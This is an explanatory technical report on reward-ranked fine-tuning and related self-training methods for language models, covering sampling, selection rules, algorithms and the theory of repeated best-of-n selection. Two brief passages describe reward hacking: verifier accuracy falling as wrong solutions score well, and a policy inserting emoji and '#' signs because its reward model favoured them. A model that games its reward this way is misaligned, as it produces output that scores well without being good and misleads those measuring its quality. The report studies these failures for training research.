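# Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) and training language models on their own judgments

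## Background: how a language model is trained to give better answers

Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) is a way of improving a language model with its own text. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a scoring system ranks them, and the developers train the model further on the highest-ranked answers, usually over several rounds. In closely related methods, the model also ranks the answers, so its own judgments determine which ones it learns from.

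### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt and everything generated so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \pi_\theta(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) \times \cdots$$

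Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_1$, $y_2$ and so on its tokens, and $\theta$ the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Lambert's *Course Prereqs*, an introduction to this kind of training, follows the usual practice of calling this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The model can give many different answers to the same question, each with some probability. If it solves a math problem one time in four, correct solutions have a total probability of one quarter, and training aims to raise it.

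A program produces a response by sampling, which means drawing each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose one token has probability 0.8 and the only alternative has probability 0.2. At temperature 1 the program uses these probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0.5 the more likely token's probability rises to about 0.94, and at temperature 2 it falls to about 0.67. At temperature 0 the program always picks the more likely token, so a hundred samples would all be the same response.

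Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible responses. Its formula is $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of response $i$, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two equally likely responses give an entropy of 0.69 nats, while a 90/10 split gives 0.33. A policy with very low entropy produces nearly the same response every time, which is a problem for any method that chooses among different responses.

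The simplest way to change a policy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the parameters to maximize the log-likelihood of those responses, which is the sum of the logarithms of their tokens' probabilities. The prompt's tokens supply context but don't count toward the sum. Since probabilities add up to one, making the example responses more likely makes other responses less likely overall. SFT has no way to mark a response as bad, so it makes the examples more likely even when they are poor.

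### Where a reward comes from

Training a model to do more than copy examples requires a reward, a number that scores a response. People can score responses, but they are slow. *Reward Signals*, a set of lecture slides from Oakland University, puts the cost of a human preference label at one to five dollars and describes the labels as noisy. Developers therefore automate the scoring in three main ways.

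A reward model is a separate model trained on preferences. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, gives the example of two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. One names Rayleigh scattering and explains it, while the other mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator picks the first, and many thousands of such choices become training data. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference:

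$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If one response scores a point higher than another, the annotator has a 73% chance of preferring it. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Responses on almost any subject can then be scored, but the scores are estimates, and they are most reliable for responses similar to the ones annotators compared.

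A verifier is a program that checks a response against a known answer or a test. One problem in GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school math problems, has a baker making four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and sharing them equally among 16 people. The verifier extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 6. In the notation of Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, a match earns 1 and anything else −1. This is as exact as a reward gets, but only mathematics, code and a few similar fields allow it, and it is exact only about the final answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the paper that introduced GSM8K, pointed out that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning. (Confusingly, the "verifiers" of that title are trained models that estimate whether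 a solution is correct. They are really a kind of reward model, and *V-STaR* (2024) uses the name outcome-supervised reward model for them.)

The third option is a judge, which is an ordinary language model instructed to score or compare responses. A developer might give it two replies to a customer's complaint and ask which one answers the complaint without inventing a refund policy. The judge's output, "the second" or perhaps "4 out of 5", becomes the reward. A developer can adapt a judge to nearly any task by writing new instructions, which takes minutes, whereas a new reward model needs new preference data. A judge's accuracy depends on the model behind it. When that model is the policy being trained, the judge is called a self-judge.

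### What training does with a reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its own samples earn a higher reward on average. Left alone, this can push the policy into strange territory where the reward model's scores mean little, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as SFT left it. The penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence,

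$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they part. If the reference splits evenly between two responses and training moves the policy to 90/10, the divergence is 0.37 nats.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the older of the two reinforcement learning algorithms that matter most here. It samples responses, scores them, and compares each score with the prediction of a second network, the value model. PPO then makes the tokens in a response more probable if the score was higher than predicted, and less probable if it was lower. It also clips each update to limit how far a single batch can move a token's probability. The value model is often as large as the model being trained, so running PPO takes a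 lot of memory and compute.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and weights each one by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of four responses is correct, it gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58.

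Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the reward can be written in terms of the policy's own probabilities, relative to the reference policy. What remains is a loss on pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. If $h(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy, the loss for one pair is

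$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)$$

Each training step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest updates for pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference policy.

*DeepSeekMath* writes all of these methods, including SFT, as the same update to a token's log-probability, multiplied by a coefficient that differs between methods. In SFT the coefficient is always 1. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the general method to which RAFT belongs, developers sample responses from the model and filter them by correctness, so the coefficient is 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones. In PPO and GRPO the coefficient can be negative, so the model learns from failures as well as successes.

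### Choosing among samples instead of training

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward without any of this machinery. It samples $n$ responses, scores them all, and shows the user only the best. This can work surprisingly well. If a policy solves a problem one time in four, 16 independent attempts will include at least one correct solution about 99% of the time, so a reliable selector could turn a mediocre policy into an excellent one.

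In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used human demonstrations to train a version of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. They then improved its answers either with reinforcement learning (PPO) or by having a reward model pick the best of 64. Human raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the model trained only on demonstrations 68% of the time, compared with 58% for PPO alone. Combining PPO with best-of-n brought little further benefit. Nakano and colleagues suggested that this was because both methods optimize against the same reward model, and because reinforcement learning had lowered the policy's entropy, leaving best-of-n less variety to choose from. The comparison isn't quite even, since best-of-64 used far more computation per question.

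On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem and returned the one that their trained verifier scored highest. With enough training data, this improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. They also ran into the entropy problem. As they fine-tuned the solution-writing model for longer, its single best guess kept improving, but the chance that at least one of 100 samples was correct fell sharply after the first few passes through the data, so they stopped after two.

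Best-of-n has to generate and score $n$ answers every time a user asks a question, even if others have asked it before, because selection doesn't change the model. Lambert notes in *Rejection Sampling* that the paid "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. RAFT moves the selection into training. It fine-tunes the policy on the best answers, so that a single sample afterwards looks more like what selection would have picked, and then repeats the process from the updated policy.

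### From game playing to self-taught reasoning

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced expert iteration, which trains a model on the output of its own search, and tested it on the board game Hex. The expert is a slow but strong tree search, which explores possible continuations and finds better moves than the neural network would choose without searching. The network, called the apprentice, learns to imitate those moves. The improved network then guides the next search, which finds even better moves. AlphaZero used the same principle to reach superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi, as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the loop to language models.

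In 2021, WebGPT's reward model and the GSM8K verifier served as the expert by picking out better answers, but nobody trained the policy on those answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) added this training step for reasoning in *STaR*, and named expert iteration as an inspiration. They started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and a few worked examples. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a training set. Zelikman and colleagues kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the fine-tuned model to generate the next batch. They repeated this until performance stopped improving.

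A model trained only on its own correct answers learns nothing from the questions it fails, so it stops improving once it stops solving new ones. One remedy, called rationalization, is to give the model the correct answer to a question it missed as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads there. Researchers then delete the hint and train the model on the reasoning as though the model had found it unaided.

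On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the trained model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. On adding numbers of up to five digits, it reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, against 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 examples without written reasoning. These results are impressive for a model that wrote nearly all of its own reasoning examples. However, they depended on an answer key, and checking answers against a key still lets some bad reasoning through. CommonsenseQA offers five choices, so a guess passes the filter one time in five, and whatever reasoning came before a lucky guess goes into the training set.

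Training on selected responses works only as well as the method used to select them, and most methods are less reliable than an answer key. Cobbe and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter verifier to choose among solutions, without training on the ones it chose. Accuracy rose as the number of solutions increased to about 400, then began to fall, probably because a larger set contains more wrong solutions that happen to score well. Researchers call it reward hacking when the measured reward goes up but the quality it is supposed to measure doesn't. In best-of-n sampling, such a mistake affects only one answer, but training on it makes similar mistakes more likely, and the next round samples from a model that already tends to make them. Lambert's exercises include a sensible check, which is to train a second copy of the model on randomly chosen responses. If the copy trained on top-ranked responses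 does no better, the ranking added nothing useful.

Using a model as its own judge makes the problem harder, because the gap in knowledge that led it to write a wrong answer may also lead it to approve that answer. But recognizing a good answer is often easier than writing one, and when it is, a model could improve by training on its own judgments. This report examines what happens to a model when the selector is imperfect or is the model itself.

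## How reward-ranked fine-tuning works

RAFT has the same goal as reinforcement learning, the highest possible average reward, which Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, write as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of prompts. For a model flexible enough to represent any distribution, the solution is easy to state: give each prompt's highest-reward response a probability of 1. Finding that response is another matter, since the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. Developers could fine-tune on a fixed collection of good responses instead, but any such collection misses most of what the best policy would write. RAFT therefore draws fresh samples from the improving model in every round.

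### The algorithm

One round goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of $b$ prompts.
2. Sample $n$ responses to each prompt from the current policy, at temperature $\lambda$.
3. Score all $b \times n$ responses with the reward model.
4. For each prompt, keep the response with the highest score and discard the others.
5. Fine-tune the current policy on the $b$ kept responses, using the ordinary SFT loss.

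The next round draws new prompts and samples from the updated policy. Training stops when the average reward stops rising.

Dong and colleagues started from LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on the preferred responses in a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. In each round, they used a batch of 2,048 prompts. With $n = 32$ responses per prompt, they scored 65,536 responses, kept 2,048, and trained the model on those for two passes. Runs with $n = 16$ or $n = 32$ took 10 to 12 rounds to level off, and runs with $n = 8$ took 15 to 18.

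### One round by hand

Suppose the batch has two prompts and the policy writes four responses to each. The reward model gives these (invented) scores:

| Response | "Why do onions make people cry?" | "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | **−0.2** |
| 3 | **2.1** | −1.5 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −1.1 |

RAFT keeps the third onion response and the second wine response. The loss for this round is

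$$L(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y_3 \mid \text{onions}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid \text{wine})$$

If the two log-probabilities are −42 and −35 before training, the loss is 77. Raising them to −38 and −33 lowers the loss to 71 and makes the onion response about 55 times as likely as before and the wine response about 7 times.

The loss doesn't include the six discarded responses. The onion response that scored 1.2 gets no credit, though it may have been nearly as good as the winner, and the wine response that scored −1.5 gets no explicit penalty. The loss doesn't include the scores either, so the winner at −0.2 counts as much as the winner at 2.1. The model trains on the −0.2 response even though it may well be a bad answer that beat three worse ones.

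### Why only the order matters

Replacing every score $r$ with $a r + c$, where $a$ is positive, doesn't change the training. The responses stay in the same order, so RAFT keeps the same ones. The constant $c$ can differ from prompt to prompt, because RAFT only compares responses to the same prompt. For example, RAFT keeps the same responses if we add 5 to all four wine scores and leave the onion scores alone.

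Ranking responses to the same prompt is convenient because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Bradley–Terry training fits only the differences between those responses' scores, so it doesn't determine whether wine questions should score higher overall than onion questions. For their PPO runs, Dong and colleagues subtracted 4.82 from every score so that the starting policy would earn roughly zero, which makes PPO more stable. The subtraction doesn't affect RAFT because it leaves the ranking unchanged. They also added random noise whose average varied between prompts, and RAFT still trained well. Ranking doesn't protect against errors that put the wrong response on top.

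Selecting across prompts gives up this advantage. Lambert describes a rule that pools the responses to all prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Applied to the table, it would keep two onion responses (2.1 and 1.2) and no wine responses. RAFT has a similar "global" version, which samples one response per prompt and keeps the top fraction of the batch. This version needs far fewer samples, but it makes sense only when scores for different prompts are comparable.

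### Hyperparameters

RAFT has few settings to tune, and the most important is probably $n$, the number of samples per prompt, which the RAFT paper writes as $K$. The starting model scored a reward of 0.77. At temperature 0.85, training with $n$ set to 8, 16 and 32 raised this to 2.18, 2.25 and 2.33. In separate timing runs at temperature 1.0, going from 8 to 32 lengthened training from 5 hours to about 7. The returns diminish quickly. If rewards are bounded, the best of $n$ samples can beat the policy's average by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\log n}$, so going from 8 samples to 32 raises that limit by only 29%. This is a good reason to run many rounds with a modest $n$ rather than a single round with a very large $n$.

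Sampling at a higher temperature makes responses more varied but lowers their average quality. Before training, the best of eight responses scored 3.41 on average at temperature 0.7 and 2.48 at temperature 1.0. After training, the models trained at these two temperatures scored almost the same (2.20 and 2.14), and the one trained at the higher temperature wrote more varied text. Dong and colleagues recommend using the highest temperature at which the responses still make sense, and sampling more responses per prompt (a larger $n$) to make up for the lower average quality.

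The last setting is optional. To keep the policy near its starting point $\pi_0$, RAFT can rank responses by an adjusted reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

This is the KL penalty from reinforcement learning, applied to each response separately. In the first round the two models are identical, so the adjustment is zero. In later rounds it can change which response RAFT keeps. Suppose the onion scores recur several rounds later, with $\beta = 0.1$. The response scoring 2.1 has a log-ratio of 12, because training has made it far more likely, while the response scoring 1.2 has a log-ratio of 2. Their adjusted rewards are 0.9 and 1.0, so RAFT now keeps the second. The choice again depends on the scale of the reward. If the reward model's scores were twice as large, the adjusted rewards would be 3.0 and 2.2, and RAFT would keep the first.

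Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.1 kept the model closer to its starting point and lowered the final reward from 2.14 to 2.03, but it hardly changed the text's fluency or diversity. The adjustment also requires extra computation, because both models have to evaluate every response.

### Why engineers like it

The steps of a RAFT round run one after another, so the models don't have to be in memory together. A program can load the policy, save all its responses to disk and unload it, then do the same with the reward model and its scores, and finally reload the policy for training. PPO usually keeps four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the value model and the reward model. On eight 48-gigabyte GPUs, PPO ran out of memory with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, so Dong and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter one for both methods, although RAFT could have run with the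 larger one. The smaller model agreed with annotators on about 76% of validation pairs, and the larger one on about 82%.

Separating the steps also leaves a file of training examples that a person can read before the model learns from them. In an early experiment, the reward model mistakenly favored responses containing emoji and the "#" sign, and the policy soon began inserting both at random in its answers. The researchers noticed the problem when the diversity of the kept responses dropped sharply, and they cleaned or deleted the affected ones. Developers can log PPO's samples too, but the model has usually trained on them before anyone reads them. Still, this kind of check mostly catches conspicuous failures, because twelve rounds of 2,048 responses produce nearly 25,000 to review, and a confident factual error is harder to spot than a stray emoji.

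### What to keep

Keeping one response per prompt suits a reward model, whose finely graded scores seldom tie. A verifier only marks responses right or wrong, so several often tie for the top score. Xiong and colleagues restate RAFT to keep all of these, which in practice means every correct response. *WHALE* (2026) does this for agents that use tools. It trains on every run that the verifier accepts, but applies the loss only to the text that the model wrote, not to the user's prompts or the tools' output. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), which trains a model to reorder lists of items, keeps only the first of eight responses that passes a strict check, which leaves it with examples for only 32% of its prompts.

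Keeping every correct solution produces many near-duplicates. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K training problem. They removed those with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation, then kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced 53 correct solutions per problem, but only about 5 distinct ones. Fine-tuning on the distinct solutions raised its test accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. A 33-billion-parameter model produced 89 correct solutions per problem but fewer than 3 distinct ones, and its accuracy didn't improve. Training with the duplicates included gave similar results to training on the distinct solutions alone, so the extra examples added little.

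A third option is to keep every sample whose reward exceeds a threshold. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) did this with translation models in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, raising the threshold in steps from as low as 0.7 to as high as 0.99. A source sentence with no sample above the threshold adds nothing new to the training set, so ReST avoids training on the best of several poor samples, as RAFT can. But it relies on scores being comparable across prompts. If the reward model scores translations of legal sentences low, ReST will drop them, whereas RAFT would keep the best translation of each sentence.

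In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) simplified ReST for mathematics and programming problems, where the reward is 0 or 1. Every cutoff between those values selects the same samples, so ReST's rising thresholds have no effect. They named the simplified method ReST-EM after expectation–maximization, a statistical procedure that similarly alternates between two steps.

### How many rounds, and from which model

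Sampling takes a lot of compute, so ReST trains on each batch several times, raising the reward threshold each time. On German-to-English translation, four such passes raised the average reward from 71.9 to 77.8. Sampling a new batch from the improved model and training on it for three more passes raised the average to 83.1.

The second batch also doubled the number of samples, so more data might explain part of that gain. Singh and colleagues tested this for ReST-EM. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 41.9% after three ordinary rounds. Fresh samples from a better model seem to help, though the difference is small and the team lacked the resources to repeat their runs and measure the variation. On programming problems, a second round made the test results worse. The researchers suspected overfitting,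 since there were only 2,342 training problems.

The methods also differ in which model they fine-tune in each round. RAFT and ReST continue from the latest one. ReST-EM, like STaR before it, goes back to the base model every time and uses the latest model only to write the training data. When Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches, both did equally well on the kind of programming problems used in training, but restarting did much better on HumanEval, a separate programming test. Continuing apparently lets small distortions accumulate from round to round. To limit this, ReST lowers the learning rate as the filtered sets shrink and keeps the original human translations in the training data. Restarting is still in use. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a vision-language model for physical-world agents, was retrained from a clean pretraining checkpoint on filtered samples from a version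 that had been through reinforcement learning.

### Whose samples

The samples can come from a model other than the one being trained. Dong and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-2.7B, which had a starting reward of −1.23. Training on its own selected responses raised the reward to 0.21, while training on selected responses from the stronger LLaMA-7B raised it to 0.74. Singh and colleagues likewise found that a small PaLM 2 model learned more from a large one's solutions than from its own, probably because the large model had solved more of the training problems. Pooling samples from several models also helps, and raised LLaMA-7B's score on GSM8K from 41.7% to 49.3%.

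*Phantom Gains* (2026) compared training on a stronger teacher model's samples with training on the model's own samples, using problems where the starting model had a low success rate. The teacher's samples made 8 to 11 new problems solvable in each run, while the model's own samples made 0 to 2 solvable. Every problem that self-trained models newly solved on the first attempt was one the starting model could already solve given many attempts. This is expected, since selection can only keep solutions that a model has already generated.

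*RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which has the same two lead authors as the GSM8K study, is the most permissive of the 2023 methods. It accepts responses from the model itself, other models or people, and usually collects them all before training starts. The table compares the five designs.

| Method | What it trains on | Rounds | Model fine-tuned in each round | Source of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
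| RAFT | Highest-scoring response to each prompt | Many | Latest model | Latest model, or a stronger one |
| RRHF | All responses, with extra weight on the best | Usually one | Starting model | Any model, or people |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning for GSM8K | Correct solutions with distinct equations, plus the original data | One | Pretrained model | One fine-tuned model, or several |
| ReST | Everything above a rising threshold, plus the original data | One or two, with several training passes each | Latest model | Latest model |
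| ReST-EM | Correct solutions, up to ten per problem | A few | Base model | Latest model |

### Learning from the rejected samples

With $n = 32$, RAFT throws away 97% of what it generates. RRHF uses all of it. It computes $p_i$, the policy's average log-probability per token for response $i$, and adds a ranking term to the usual SFT loss on the best response:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j)$$

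A pair adds to this loss only when the policy gives the lower-reward response the higher probability. Once the policy's order matches the reward's order, the term is zero and no longer changes the policy. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, a single response from the trained model earned an average reward of −1.03 or −0.96, depending on the sampling method, which was close to the −0.97 for the best of four responses from the starting model.

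RIFT is a recent and more direct attempt. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, give each correct response a reward of +1 and each incorrect one −0.2. The obvious next step is to multiply each response's log-probability by its reward and maximize the sum, but this goes badly wrong. As a wrong response's probability approaches zero, its logarithm heads toward minus infinity, so training can always improve the sum by making that response even less likely. It does so at the expense of everything else the model has learned. RIFT therefore keeps the logarithm for correct responses and uses the plain probability for incorrect ones:

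$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}\big[\,r \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{incorrect}}\big[\,r\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

A wrong response can now lower the loss by at most 0.2 times its current probability, and the push to make it less likely weakens as its probability falls. As written, the formula uses the probability of the whole response, which is tiny. Even if the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a 300-token response has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion, so the second term would have almost no effect unless an implementation applies it token by token.

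With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, RIFT averaged 48.7% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.8% for training on correct responses alone. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the averages were 44.3% and 42.4%. It's hard to know how much of the improvement comes from the rejected samples, because Liu and colleagues also trained RIFT at a fifth of the learning rate they used for the comparison method.

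DPO is an alternative that trains on pairs of responses, preferring a correct one to an incorrect one, so it can't use a problem where every response is wrong. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) tested DPO alongside a descendant of RRHF and found that accuracy stopped improving halfway through training if the pairs were chosen at random, but three-quarters of the way through if the model itself judged which responses to pair.

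### Easy prompts fill the training set

Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. A rule that keeps every correct response from ten samples of each will typically collect nine solutions to the first problem and one to the second, so the model trains mostly on what it can already do. RAFT's original rule keeps one response per prompt, which avoids this imbalance but uses fewer of the correct solutions.

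Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, measured the imbalance between easy and hard problems in MetaMathQA, a widely used dataset built by this kind of filtering. The dataset had no new solutions for 51.1% of the hardest MATH training problems. The hardest category supplied only 10.5% of the solutions, although it was the largest category in the original data. Stronger models worsen the imbalance in one respect, because they solve more problems on every attempt. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model got all eight samples right for 65.5% of its 40,000 training reactions. Those reactions would have supplied about three quarters of the training set if the researchers had kept every correct sample. They kept only one or two samples per reaction from this group, which cut the group's share to a third.

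ReST-EM applies a milder version of the same remedy by limiting each problem to ten solutions. Other methods drop some prompts altogether. *SlimSearcher* (2026), which trains web-search agents, keeps only questions that a model answers correctly in some but not all of four attempts, then picks the correct attempt that used the fewest resources. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) also discards prompts that a model never solves, but keeps a controlled share of easy ones.

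These filters reduce the excess of easy examples without producing any more hard ones. *Better, Faster* (2026) reports more than 500 training problems for which even the fairly strong Qwen2.5-7B found no correct solution. One response is to sample more solutions to hard problems. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) allows up to 100 attempts at difficult problems and 2 at easy ones. Tong and colleagues kept sampling until each problem had a set number of correct solutions, or in a second version until the hardest problems had the most. Both versions beat ordinary filtering with training sets of the same size. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) instead shows the model its own wrong answers, asks it to correct them, and adds the successful corrections to the training data.

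Even with these remedies, checking only the final answer lets through the largest share of flawed solutions on hard problems, which are the ones that most need extra samples. Suppose flawed reasoning happens to reach the right answer in 1% of attempts. Then about 2% of the accepted solutions are flawed on a problem that the model properly solves half the time, but half are flawed on a problem that it properly solves only 1% of the time.

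## Theory: what repeated selection does to a model

RAFT's two main steps, selection and fine-tuning, can be analyzed exactly if we assume that the reward function stays fixed as the policy changes and that fine-tuning perfectly reproduces the distribution of selected responses. Real training never quite meets these conditions, but the ideal case shows in what direction repeated selection pushes the policy and how fast the policy could move.

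### The distribution after one round

Fix a prompt, and let $p(y)$ be the probability that the policy gives to response $y$. Let $F(r)$ be the cumulative distribution of the reward, which is the probability that a random response scores $r$ or less. Assume that rewards vary continuously, so that two samples never tie. Best-of-n returns $y$ when one of the $n$ samples is $y$ and the other $n-1$ all score lower. The winning sample can be any of the $n$, and the others all score lower with probability $F(r(y))^{n-1}$, so the new distribution is

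$$q_n(y) = n \, p(y) \, F(r(y))^{n-1}$$

With $n = 4$, the best response becomes four times as likely as before. A response at the median becomes half as likely, and one that beats only a tenth of the others becomes 250 times less likely. Responses above the 63rd percentile become more likely, and those below it become less likely. Best-of-n therefore suppresses bad responses much more strongly than it promotes good ones.

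Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), whose method *BOND* trains a policy to imitate best-of-n, show that best-of-n sampling gives exactly the policy that maximizes a reinforcement learning objective, the average of $\log F(r(y))$ minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. This objective depends only on each response's rank, and it mostly rewards avoiding terrible answers because the logarithm drops steeply near zero. They conjecture that these two features make best-of-n harder to exploit than ordinary reinforcement learning.

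### How far one round moves the policy

Let $u = F(r(y))$ be a response's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Under the starting policy, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. Selection multiplies the probability of a response at rank $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_n \,\|\, p) = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{q_n}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

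The last step holds because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ after selection. The result is 0.64 nats for $n = 4$, 1.20 for $n = 8$ and 2.50 for $n = 32$.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact for language models, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better response certain, which is a divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 2.50 nats for $n = 32$ and keeps growing with $n$.

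The bound is tight when the same response is unlikely to turn up twice among the samples. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the bound is off by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is about 0.002 nats for $n = 32$ and a $\delta$ of one in a million. It should be nearly tight for long answers scored by a reward model. It is looser for a verifier's right-or-wrong scores, because many responses tie. If a quarter of a model's responses are correct, selecting the correct ones can never move the policy by more than $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats.

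The limit on the gain in reward also has an explicit form. For rewards between 0 and $B$, Dong and colleagues put it at

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{B^2}{2}\log n}$$

This bound is more useful for estimating how fast the gain grows with $n$ than for estimating its size. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound for $n = 8$ is 1.02, but no policy can gain more than 1.

Reward models usually produce unbounded scores. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) assumes only that extreme rewards are about as rare as under a normal distribution. In that case, no training method can raise the average reward by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of rewards under the starting policy. The table compares this limit with the gain from best-of-n when rewards are exactly normal.

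| $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Limit on the gain, in units of $\sigma$ | Gain from best-of-n, in units of $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.55 | 1.42 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 2.23 | 2.07 |

Best-of-n gets more than 90% of the largest improvement any method could achieve with the same KL divergence.

### Each round multiplies the selection

Suppose fine-tuning matches $q_n$ exactly and each round samples from the policy produced by the previous one. The best of $n$ samples scores $r$ or less only if all $n$ do, so after one round the cumulative distribution of reward is $F^n$. After a second round it is $(F^n)^n = F^{n^2}$, and after $t$ rounds it is $F^{n^t}$. As Sessa and colleagues point out, $t$ rounds of best-of-$n$ are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-$n^t$ from the starting policy.

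With $n = 4$, the chance that a response comes from the original top tenth is $1 - 0.9^{4^t}$ after $t$ rounds:

| Rounds | Equivalent to | From the original top 10% | From the original top 1% | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One sample | 10% | 1% | 0 |
| 1 | Best of 4 | 34% | 4% | 0.64 |
| 2 | Best of 16 | 81% | 15% | 1.84 |
| 3 | Best of 64 | 99.9% | 47% | 3.17 |
| 4 | Best of 256 | Nearly 100% | 92% | 4.55 |

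Three rounds use 12 samples per prompt, while the same selection in a single round would take 64. Sessa and colleagues extend this reasoning and propose many rounds with $n = 2$, the smallest value that still allows selection.

The same arithmetic limits which responses selection can find. Each round multiplies a response's probability by at most $n$, so a response that starts at one in a billion can reach at most 256 in a billion after these four rounds, and in practice the model will almost certainly never sample it.

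### What exact fitting assumes

Taken literally, the $n^t$ result gives absurdly large numbers. Dong and colleagues' runs with $n = 32$ lasted at least ten rounds, and $32^{10}$ is about $10^{15}$. Their actual gains were smaller than the gain predicted for the first round alone. At temperature 0.85, the best of eight responses from the starting model had an average reward of 2.91, which exact fitting would have reached in one round. All the rounds together raised the average reward only from 0.77 to 2.18, about two-thirds of the gain predicted for the first.

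Exact fitting requires unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution over responses to every prompt. In each round, RAFT trains the model on one selected response to each of a couple of thousand prompts, and the model has to generalize from those to every other prompt.

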